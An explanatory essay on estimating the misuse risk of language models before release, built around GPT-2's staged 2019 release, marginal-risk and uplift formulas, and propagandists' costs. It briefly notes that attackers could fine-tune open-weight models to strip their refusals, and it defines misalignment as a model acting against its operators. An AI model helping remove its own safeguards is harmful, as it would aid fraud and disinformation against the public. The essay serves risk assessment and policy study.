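# Whether the misuse risk of a language model can be judged before release, and what its size reveals

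## GPT-2 and the argument for holding back larger models

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that generates text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, an AI laboratory, announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the largest one to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then released the rest from smallest to largest, finishing in November. This order rests on the assumption that a bigger model is more dangerous, and other developers and some lawmakers have since made similar assumptions.

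Misuse risk is the expected harm from people who deliberately use a model to do damage. It excludes accidents and ordinary errors. This risk is hard to judge before release because it depends on both the model and what many strangers will try to do with it.

### What a language model does

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can take up to 1,024 tokens of preceding text into account. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

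p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The program writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and recomputing the probabilities for the next position. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. OpenAI warned in its notes on the model that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction". Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, quotes this warning on its GPT-2 page.

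The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, a computer runs the model over a large body of text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes training four models this way on about 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text. As a rough quality filter, the researchers used only pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and other users had voted up. A model's "size" usually means its number of parameters, which was about 1.5 billion for the largest of the four. The trained parameter values, saved in a file, are called the weights. Anyone with that file can run or alter the model without the developer's involvement.

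Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so a developer can use a great deal of it on a fairly small model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

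A sampling rule turns a model's probabilities into text. Suppose that after "The minister denied the" a model gives 30 percent to "allegations", 20 percent to "claims", and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens, many of them absurd. Always taking the most likely token produces repetitive prose, while drawing freely from the whole list will eventually produce something absurd. Users can lower the "temperature", which shifts the odds towards the most likely tokens. They can also draw only from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, such as the top 40 (top-k sampling), or only from the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability (top-p or nucleus sampling). Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, note that other researchers developed nucleus sampling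 after the February announcement. So the text people can get from a model may improve after release even though its weights stay the same.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and it often takes far less data and computing power than building a model from scratch. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing GPT-2, describes fine-tuning the model on Amazon reviews, after which OpenAI could specify the star rating and product category of the reviews it generated.

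### Publishing weights and selling access

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A developer can instead keep the weights, run the model on its own servers and let customers send text and get text back, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. OpenAI eventually published all the weights of GPT-2. It kept the weights of the successor, GPT-3, and opened an API in June 2020.

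OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access through an API instead of releasing the weights. The API brought in money. Very large models were expensive to run, so few smaller firms could have used the weights anyway. Keeping the model on its own servers also made it easier for OpenAI to respond to misuse. It reviewed each application before it went live and said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faked grassroots campaigns). The commercial and safety motives both favored the API, which is a reason to look for cases where control over the server made a practical difference. OpenAI (2024) described one in a comment to a US government inquiry on open weights. The company and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have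 run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

Developers also cannot recall published weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of risks from general-purpose AI, nobody can roll back all existing copies of a downloaded model or make sure that they receive safety updates. OpenAI accepted this when it returned to open weights in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that determined attackers could fine-tune the new models to bypass their refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this irreversibility makes every step before an open-weight release matter more.

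### The release of GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published its announcement, a technical paper and the weights of the smallest model, with 124 million parameters. It held back the three larger models, the training data and the training code. (Early posts gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million. In the notes to OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository, the laboratory put its original figures down to an error.) The announcement named four malicious uses that OpenAI could imagine:

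- generating misleading news articles;
- impersonating other people online;
- automating abusive or faked content for social media;
- automating spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money.

People could already produce fake content and run disinformation campaigns without a language model, but OpenAI worried that the new systems would make both cheaper and increase their volume. Its announcement included hand-picked sample texts to illustrate this concern. OpenAI called its decision to hold back the weights an experiment, wrote that it did not know whether the decision was right, and expected that some researchers would be able to reproduce the model. Holding back the weights would limit who could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications.

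In May OpenAI released the 355 million parameter model and named its method "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models gradually so that people had time to study each one before the next was released. It shared the two larger models privately with partners in AI and security research, and it published about 250,000 sample outputs for each model and sampling setting to help others study detection, bias and misuse. OpenAI linked size to misuse risk most plainly in this update, where it wrote that the 355 million parameter model carried a higher risk than the smallest model but a "substantially lower" risk than the 1.5 billion parameter model.

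The update put no number on either comparison. OpenAI said the models differed in how easily they produced coherent text. The other factors it weighed included how much human work generating text still required, how soon others might publish something similar, signs of real-world use, and the demand for harmless uses. Few of these concern the model's size. OpenAI also believed that many actors could already train a system as capable as the 355 million parameter model. If so, withholding it would have given little protection.

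OpenAI released the 774 million parameter model in August, along with a template legal agreement that laboratories could use to share unreleased models. By then, four partners were studying the models for OpenAI. Cornell studied whether people fell for generated disinformation, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection after fine-tuning. OpenAI planned to release the last model within a few months unless a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774 million parameter model, changed its mind. It had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that outside researchers disagreed about whether OpenAI had held the models back out of caution or for publicity.

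OpenAI published the 1.5 billion parameter model on 5 November 2019, the date of ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019). OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. It also said that surveyed readers had found the model's text only slightly more credible than the previous model's. Although other developers had released larger models since August, OpenAI continued with its original plan for a staged release so that the field would have one complete case to learn from.

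### The argument in five premises

OpenAI gave its reasons piecemeal over these nine months. Put in order, they come to something like this:

1. The model can write text that is useful to malicious actors.
2. Larger versions do so better, so that size ranks the models by danger.
3. Such text would add to the harm that malicious actors already do.
4. The developer can learn enough before release to judge the risk.
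5. Holding a model back does more good than harm.

These premises imply that the developer should publish the small models first and keep the large one until it has studied the risk. But if the text is of no use to malicious actors, or adds nothing to what they do already, there is no harm to prevent. If size is a poor guide to risk, caution may still be justified, but the developer needs another way to decide which model to be cautious about. And if the developer cannot learn enough about a model before release, it has no good grounds for releasing or withholding it and must rely on some rule for acting under uncertainty.

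A sample text shows that the model can produce a plausible fake at least once, but premise 1 requires evidence that the model is useful to a malicious person. Its text has to do the job he wants done without taking more money or time than he is willing to spend, including the time spent discarding failures. OpenAI itself reported that a good sample took a few tries. That may suit a propagandist who reads everything before posting it, but be useless to someone who wants to run thousands of accounts unattended. Trials that set people realistic tasks would support the premise if the model's text worked on its intended readers, and would count against it if participants mostly discarded the output.

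Premise 2 is a strong claim because it asserts an ordering by size, not just a tendency. Solaiman and colleagues defended staging because performance "tends to improve with model size", and test scores mostly do rise with size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, Radford and colleagues reported accuracies of 46, 55, 60 and 63 percent from the smallest model to the largest. But on predicting common nouns missing from children's stories, the 774 million parameter model scored 93.45 percent and the largest 93.30. Both tests measure prediction, while the premise needs a measure of harmful usefulness that rises with size across different tasks, including after fine-tuning. The premise would fail if smaller models regularly matched or beat larger ones at something harmful, or if other factors outweighed size. Solaiman and colleagues gave training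 data as an example of such a factor. GROVER, a news-writing model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, generated believable news more reliably than GPT-2 because of its training data, while GPT-2's more general training might make it easier to misuse in other ways. They thought it unclear how to compare the misuse potential of such models.

Premise 3 concerns marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what malicious actors could do without it. Propagandists can already hire writers and spammers have templates, so testing the premise requires comparing similar people working with and without the model. Solaiman and colleagues suggested measuring the time and expertise needed to produce a given amount of text of a given quality. If the model reduced neither, the premise would fail for that task. The result also depends heavily on which other tools are available.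 Larger models from other developers were available by November 2019, so releasing the 1.5 billion parameter model then would have added less risk than releasing the same model in February. The comparison is still difficult, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones as unclear.

OpenAI itself had doubts about premise 4 from the start. TechRadar's *AI news writing system deemed too dangerous to release* quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy, as saying that one has to experiment with a model to find out what it can do, and that many people outside OpenAI were better at thinking up malicious uses. Staged release partly addresses this by letting the public experiment with a smaller model. But this depends on premise 2, because experience with the small model is informative only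 if misuse of the large one will be of the same kind.

OpenAI watched public forums, where it could see amateurs and people with moderate programming skills discussing misuse, but it could hardly see well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers, whom Solaiman and colleagues judged the most likely to have both the means and the motive. Finding no misuse on a forum is therefore poor evidence about governments, though it is fair evidence about amateurs. The best support for premise 4 would be a record of risk forecasts that were written before release and matched later misuse. Serious uses that no test had looked for would count against it, as would large gains from fine-tuning or better sampling that the developer had not accounted for.

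Premise 5 weighs the harms of waiting against the benefits. One reason to wait is that a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one. Waiting also has drawbacks. Programmers were already using the smaller GPT-2 models to complete code, others were using them to correct grammar, and researchers who want to build detectors need text from the model. To support the premise, we would need evidence that people used the delay, say by building detectors or learning to distrust what they read, and that nobody else released an equivalent model in the meantime. Solaiman and colleagues write that before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems.

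## What an estimate of misuse risk has to contain

In May 2019 OpenAI called one version of GPT-2 riskier than another without explaining how to calculate the risk of either. Misuse risk is an expected harm, calculated by multiplying the damage of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 million in damage therefore counts the same as a certain loss of $10,000.

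### Misuse, capability and other sources of harm

Capability is what a model can do, usually as shown by a test. Misuse risk also depends on who has the model, what they want and what obstacles they face. A model that writes perfect phishing emails poses no misuse risk while only honest people have access to it. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, formally treats risk as something that can change with the conditions of deployment rather than as a fixed property of the model.

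Company safety rules do not always distinguish what a model can do from the harm it is expected to add. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds at which developers promise extra precautions against cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold depends on the model's capabilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

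Accidents are separate from misuse because nobody intends the harm, as when a patient asks a model about a drug and gets a dangerously wrong dose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, argues that ordinary engineering practices such as testing can greatly reduce such mistakes. These practices help less against someone who is looking for whatever the tests missed.

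Misalignment is a third source of harm, in which the model acts against the instructions or goals of the people operating it. In misuse, the model may work exactly as its user wishes. A low estimate of misuse risk is therefore no evidence that a model is safe in other respects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current techniques for making models follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. When the US government drafted guidance on misuse by malicious actors, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked for future guidance on accidents and misalignment (*Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, 2024).

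### Marginal risk and uplift

Most of the harms that OpenAI listed in 2019 existed before GPT-2, so the total amount of spam or propaganda in the world reveals little about the effect of releasing it. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm that the release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around this idea for models with public weights. The comparison can be with older technology, such as web search, or with a model that the developer keeps on its own servers. Their framework has six steps:

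1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be low when attackers look for flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use language models to find the flaws too. They judged it to be considerable when people make sexual images of real people without consent. People had long faked such images with photo-editing software, but image models that users could fine-tune on a particular person made this much easier for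 non-experts, and there were already victims.

Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. This does not make those six studies wrong, but none of them was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps cover only threats that somebody has thought of and do not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

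Uplift is narrower than marginal risk. It is the measured increase in people's success at a harmful task when they have the model. If 30 percent of participants complete a task with a search engine and 40 percent with a search engine and the model, the uplift is 10 percentage points. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to cover three separate effects, which are a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack richer or better-defended victims. A trial that records only success rates would miss the last two.

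Both quantities depend on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own. If each new model is compared only with the previous one and adds 5 percent to the possible harm, every release looks minor, but ten releases raise the total by 63 percent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns developers of open-weight models against justifying each release by comparison with their last. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern about shifting baselines in general. Yet Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to cite marginal risk relative to competitors when it decides to deploy a model, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).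 An estimate of marginal risk should therefore state its baseline and give both the added harm in absolute terms and the total.

### A formula for the added harm

A simple version of the calculation divides malicious actors into types and adds up the harm from each:

added harm = Σᵢ (Nᵢ × tᵢ × Δsᵢ × dᵢ) − B

N is the number of actors of type i, t is the chance that each of them tries, Δs is how much the model raises their chance of success, and d is the damage per success. B is the damage that defenders prevent by responding to the release. B excludes defenses already in place, such as spam filters, because these have already lowered the chance of success.

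In an invented example, there are 1,000 potential fraudsters, 10 percent of whom try, and each success costs the victims $2,000. The model raises the chance of success from 20 to 25 percent. The added harm is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × $2,000, or $10,000, before any response from defenders. If the model also makes fraud so easy that another 100 people try it, they add another $50,000, because they would not have tried without the model and so their whole 25 percent success rate counts as added. A trial that measured uplift among experienced fraudsters would find only the first, smaller effect. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a joint study by OpenAI and researchers at Stanford and Georgetown, predicted that cheaper text would attract new propagandists in this way.

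The chance of success usually depends on several steps, and a model may help with only one of them. According to the same study, a propagandist needs a model that can write realistic text, reliable access to that model, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that will believe it. Suppose the text is good enough 90 percent of the time, gets past a platform's moderators 10 percent of the time, and then persuades readers 10 percent of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.9 percent. A model that writes good enough text 99 percent of the time raises it to only 0.99 percent.

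A developer can study some of these terms before release, but none of them completely:

| Term | What the developer can study beforehand | What depends on the world afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors (N) | Records of similar crimes and campaigns | Who obtains the model or a copy of it |
| Chance that each tries (t) | The cost and difficulty of running the model | Publicity, easier interfaces, rival tools |
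| Added chance of success (Δs) | Trials of people working with and without the model | Fine-tuning, better sampling, real victims |
| Damage per success (d) | Losses in past cases | New targets and larger attacks |
| Damage prevented (B) | The accuracy of detectors on the model's text | Whether platforms and police react, and how attackers adapt |

The added chance of success is the term that a developer can best measure by experiment. Estimates of the others rest mostly on history and expert opinion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk in a world without language models from historical frequencies, incident reports and experts' corrections. Even that baseline can be very uncertain. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.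 Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change each term for one type of attack. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities of success. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a count has no upper limit. In Murray and colleagues' models of nine types of attack, current AI added risk in seven, and no single term accounted for most of the increase. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

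How a developer releases a model also affects the result. Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use through an API, is lower for one that only approved customers can use, and can be higher for open weights because the developer loses control of the copies. The researchers assumed these values, since nobody has measured them.

A model's size can affect two terms of the estimate in opposite directions. A larger model may raise the chance of success, but it also costs more to run, which may deter some people from trying. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on one's own hardware took at least $200,000 worth of processors. Without any change to the weights, renting computers or using a hosting service lowers that barrier,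 and a simple interface lets people without technical skills use a model of any size.

### Three tiers of malicious actor

OpenAI's 2019 report on the release divided malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little skill and few resources, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier was people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for governments.

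Solaiman and colleagues found discussion of misusing GPT-2 on the public forums where the lower two tiers talk, but it had declined by mid-May 2019. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement. The participants showed little technical understanding. There were a few explicit plans for misuse but no clear sharing of malicious code. Programmers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, where many malicious groups organize. OpenAI saw potential for misuse in these bots but little immediate risk, since turning them into a complete malicious application would take time.

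These observations suggest that few people in the lower tiers would try anything serious soon. But that estimate could change even if the model's weights stayed the same. Solaiman and colleagues feared that somebody would build a simple public tool for producing text in bulk, as others had done for faking videos and flooding websites with traffic. They called this a substantial threat and found its timing hard to predict.

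OpenAI said much less about the top tier. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it could not devote significant resources to tracking such groups and thought governments and specialist companies were better equipped to do so. The formula's number of actors and their chance of trying are therefore almost unknown for this tier, which could probably do the most damage per success. The added chance of success is also hard to guess. A government can hire writers, which should make the model less useful to it, but it also has the staff to get more out of the model. Murray and colleagues' later results for cyberattacks showed no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more.

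OpenAI concluded that staged release would mainly affect the low and middle tiers of malicious actors. Those were also the tiers it could monitor, so neither its monitoring nor its release policy did much about state-backed groups.

### What cheaper writing is worth to a propagandist

In 2019, OpenAI's main argument about propaganda was that language models would make it cheaper. How much this matters depends on writing's share of the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign spends $20,000 on writing and $80,000 on running fake accounts, avoiding the platforms' moderators, and choosing where to post. Even if text became free, the same campaign would cost $80,000, so the original $100,000 would pay for at most 25 percent more campaigning (100/80 = 1.25), as long as the propagandist kept the same mix of text and distribution. If writing were half the cost, the budget would pay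 for twice as much.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated how much a language model would save on the writing itself. Musser took wages and workloads mainly from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda outfits. These gave pay of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Drawing values at random from these ranges gave an average cost of $0.44 for a human-written post, compared with a computing cost of $0.0006 to $0.024 for a post from a language model.

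Musser thought that most propagandists would still have a person check the model's output, so he compared the two methods as follows. Let w be the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, and c the computing cost per output. Let α be how many times faster a person can obtain and check an output than write a post, and p the share of outputs that are usable, if necessary after a light edit. The model is cheaper when

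(w / αL + c) / p < w / L

Dividing by p accounts for the outputs that the checker rejects. Musser let α range from 2 to 10, based loosely on studies of programmers using AI. On average, the model became cheaper when about 25 percent of its outputs were usable, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 51 percent. With 75 percent usable, the average saving over a campaign of 10 million posts was $3 million, or about two thirds of the writing cost, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

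The formula also shows how much a better model is worth to a propagandist. Suppose a post costs 44 cents to write by hand, checking is five times as fast as writing, and the computing for each output costs one cent. Each output then costs about 10 cents to produce and check. A usable post costs about 39 cents if a quarter of outputs are usable, 20 cents if half are, 13 cents if three quarters are, and 10 cents if all are. Going from a quarter to a half saves 19 cents a post, but going from three quarters to all saves only 3. So even if larger models reliably produced more usable text, equal improvements would save this propagandist less each time, and if fewer than about 22 percent of outputs were usable, writing by hand would be cheaper. Improvements near 100 percent might be worth much more to someone who wants to post without any checking.

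Musser also considered whether a developer could deter propagandists by monitoring its API and banning them. If their only alternative was to write by hand, and 75 percent of the model's outputs were usable, the developer would have to catch about 4 percent of outputs to deter them completely. But if an open model with 70 percent usable outputs was available, monitoring could add no more than about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, because propagandists would switch to the open model. Training their own model secretly did not make sense for most governments either, because at an assumed cost of $4.6 million it was cheaper than fine-tuning an open model only above roughly 410 million posts. On these figures, how much a developer gains by restricting access depends largely on what other developers have published.

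These savings apply to writing, and Musser notes that running a large network of accounts often costs more. He assumes an existing propaganda outlet that has already paid for its accounts. In the invented campaign above, cutting the writing bill by two thirds would free enough money to expand the campaign by only about 15 percent. Kapoor and colleagues, who graded seven papers including Musser's, found that it set out the threat and its assumptions clearly. But they found no evidence in it on demand for the extra content, its effect on readers, or the cost of distributing it. The estimate may be too low in one respect, because Musser does not count improvements in quality. A model that writes fluently in the readers' language could help foreign propagandists avoid the clumsy phrasing that often gives them away.

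### Comparing two models

Musser's p applies to one task, and a model that writes usable short posts may fail at long articles. This makes it hard to rank models by danger. For example, Solaiman and colleagues did not know how to compare GROVER, a news-writing model, with the more general GPT-2.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people want to forge news and 200 want to send spam. A specialized model like GROVER would raise the forgers' chance of success by 20 percentage points and the spammers' by 1, which makes two more successful forgeries and two more successful spam campaigns. A general model like GPT-2 would raise the chances by 10 and 3 points, which makes one more forgery and six more spam campaigns. The specialized model is then more dangerous only if a forgery does more than four times as much damage as a spam campaign. Tests of the two models could not show which is more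 dangerous without some estimate of the number of forgers and spammers and the damage they do. Fine-tuning complicates the comparison, because a spammer could train either model on his own messages, and Solaiman and colleagues expected some models to be easier than others to adapt to new topics and languages.

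## The examples of malicious text and what they show

Musser's cost estimate depended on the share of a model's outputs that a propagandist could use. OpenAI, journalists and academics published many examples of text from GPT-2 and similar models, but few of them show how large this share is. Measuring it requires counting the unusable outputs too, and readers have to be shown the text before anyone can measure its effect on them. Most of the examples in the debate show only that models can produce such text.

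### OpenAI's own samples

OpenAI illustrated its announcement in February 2019 with eight texts from the 1.5 billion parameter model, each continuing an opening a person wrote. An archived version of the post lists how many tries each text took. Three came on the first try: a news item about nuclear material stolen from a train, a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*, and a continuation of OpenAI's own description of GPT-2. A gossip item about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting took two tries, a homework essay on the American Civil War five, and a news story about English-speaking unicorns ten. A speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a diatribe against recycling took 25 each.

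The nuclear theft story is the closest of these to a dangerous hoax. It reads like a wire report and quotes officials, but it misnames the US Energy Secretary and places Research Triangle Park, which is in North Carolina, at the University of Cincinnati. The Next Web, a technology news site that reprinted the text, thought the story was easy to prove false. That is true for anyone who checks, but someone skimming a news feed might not check. The diatribe against recycling is the closest to propaganda, and it is a poor example even after 25 tries. It blames recycling for obesity and mentions packaging materials four times in one sentence.

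The number of tries doesn't measure how often the model fails. In their technical paper, Radford and colleagues describe the unicorn story as a pick from ten samples, but some of the other nine may have been nearly as good. A low number can also mislead, because OpenAI chose which openings to show. If its staff tried many openings and published only those that worked at once, the label "first try" would make the model look more reliable than it was. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had chosen the samples by hand and that this involved "some meta-cherry-picking", although it believed the samples were "not too unrepresentative".

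OpenAI gave one estimate of the model's success rate: it seemed to produce reasonable text about half the time on topics that were common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. On technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. Typical failures included repetition, sudden changes of topic and physical impossibilities such as fires burning under water. The estimate is useful but rough, since OpenAI did not define "reasonable" or say how many outputs it was based on. Reasonable text may also be no use for a particular fraud.

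Radford and colleagues also printed unselected outputs. They gave the model random passages from web pages outside its training data and let it continue them. The largest model kept to the style of each passage but got many facts wrong. It invented a Spanish king called Ferdinand IX, and it placed the birth of an army captain in 1829 "during the Revolution". Of six continuations of the same cake recipe, one changed the subject to a card with kittens on it. Such mistakes matter even to a hoaxer who doesn't care about truth, because they can expose the hoax. Only eleven of the unselected continuations came from the largest model, too few for a reliable success rate, and none of them involved a malicious task.

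The product-review generator was OpenAI's most direct demonstration of a malicious use. Fine-tuning let OpenAI control the ratings and products in the reviews, which is the control a business would need to praise its own goods or damage a rival's. But OpenAI published no count of usable reviews and no test with shoppers. Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. Solaiman and colleagues report that a simple detector built for the original model was right only 76 percent of the time on the fine-tuned reviews, where guessing would score 50 percent.

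### Picking the best output

Cherry-picking means generating many outputs and showing only the best. Let p be the chance that a single output is good enough, and assume that each try is independent of the others. The chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of getting at least one good output in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one output in ten is good, 25 tries yield at least one good output 93 percent of the time.

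| Share of outputs that are good | 1 try | 10 tries | 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 22% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | 93% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If one person's model succeeds half the time and another's succeeds a tenth of the time, both people will very probably have something impressive to publish after 25 tries each. A reader who sees only the published samples cannot tell that one model is five times as reliable as the other, so hand-picked samples are particularly bad evidence for comparing models. Researchers at Cornell who tested GPT-2's news stories on readers switched from hand-picked to automatically produced stories in their second study, partly because hand-picking had hidden the weaker outputs.

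A malicious user can also pick the best outputs, and for some purposes this is a good reply to the complaint about cherry-picking. Suppose he wants a single fake article that he hopes will spread widely. If one draft in ten is good, he needs ten drafts on average, and at two minutes each he can read them in 20 minutes. In that case it is right to judge the model by its best output, because that is the only one the public will see. But he still has to recognize the best draft, and a foreign propagandist who uses a model because his English is poor may not notice which draft sounds odd.

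The reply fails when he wants thousands of texts and has nobody to read them. To post 10,000 good comments from the same model, he would have to read about 100,000 outputs, which would take more than 800 hours at 30 seconds each. If he posts 10,000 unread, about 9,000 will be bad. Even at OpenAI's figure of one in two, 5,000 would be bad and could expose the accounts behind them. As late as November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to get convincing template messages out of a language model consistently without a lot of human oversight.

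A second program could filter out some of the bad text. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are good, a filter that keeps 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones would pass 90 of each, raising the share of good text from a tenth to a half. Such filters work best when the fault is easy to recognize, like stray advertising or a negative review among positive ones, while a story that contradicts itself halfway through is much harder to catch.

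Bad text is also good enough for some jobs. A spammer loses little when a recipient deletes a garbled message, if enough of the others work. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute similarly argued that when extremists flood the comments under popular videos, what the comments say may matter little as long as they roughly answer the original post. A success rate of 10 percent could therefore be adequate for vandalism but far too low for a network of fake journalists, so a developer cannot judge the danger from the rate without knowing the job.

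### What journalists got from the model

OpenAI let some journalists try the large model before the announcement. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opens with a fake report that Russia had declared war on the United States. The prompt already contained the declaration of war and said that Donald Trump had accidentally done something to cause it. GPT-2 added that he had fired a missile, and it invented statements from the Russian government and the White House. The lie therefore came mostly from the person who wrote the prompt, and the model saved him the work of turning it into a news story.

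Wired magazine gave GPT-2 a prompt that made no claim, "Hillary Clinton and George Soros". According to Robitzski's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous*, those words were enough to get the kind of political conspiracy story that appears on unreliable right-wing websites. Unlike the Russian example, this shows that GPT-2 had learned from its training data which accusations go with which names, so a user could get a conspiracy theory without thinking of one. Robitzski also writes that the model worked only about half the time, but OpenAI gave that estimate only for familiar topics.

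Neither test involved a survey of readers or a published count of attempts. MIT Technology Review added that the model often produced gibberish that was coherent only on the surface, or text that seemed to come straight from online news. Unlike most of the coverage, its journalists reported the failures as well as the success, but "often" could mean a fifth of the outputs or four fifths.

Jack Clark of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that his team had found it quite easy to generate malicious-seeming text, and that the technology could be used for disinformation within one or two years if it matured. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, was less worried because people could easily write fake news themselves. Both could be right, since Clark was talking about what the model could produce and Socher about how much that added to what people could already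 do. The Russian story and the conspiracy theory don't refute Socher's objection, because a competent hoaxer could have written either in a few minutes. Refuting it would require samples showing that the model saves a lot of labor over many texts.

The choice of testers was also disputed. The Next Web quotes the language researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Journalists can quickly find a striking example, but estimating a success rate takes a defined task, a large random sample and someone to grade it. Outside researchers could not begin such work on the large model's text until OpenAI published its collection of sample outputs in May. According to The Next Web, OpenAI later said it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had been unsure that it was safe, a position that fits the February examples better than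 the headlines do.

### Tests with readers

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) went further than OpenAI's announcement by asking readers to rate the output of a news-writing model, GROVER. The researchers trained GROVER on 120 gigabytes of news articles together with their headlines, authors, dates and web domains. A user can supply some of these details and have GROVER write an article to match. To test it on propaganda, the researchers took the details of real articles from known propaganda sites and had the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters like the largest GPT-2, write new articles from them and then rewrite the headlines.

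Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated 100 articles of each kind on a scale from 1 to 3. Three people judged each article. The average trustworthiness score was 2.19 for the human-written propaganda and 2.42 for GROVER's versions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). For ordinary news, the raters scored the human originals higher.

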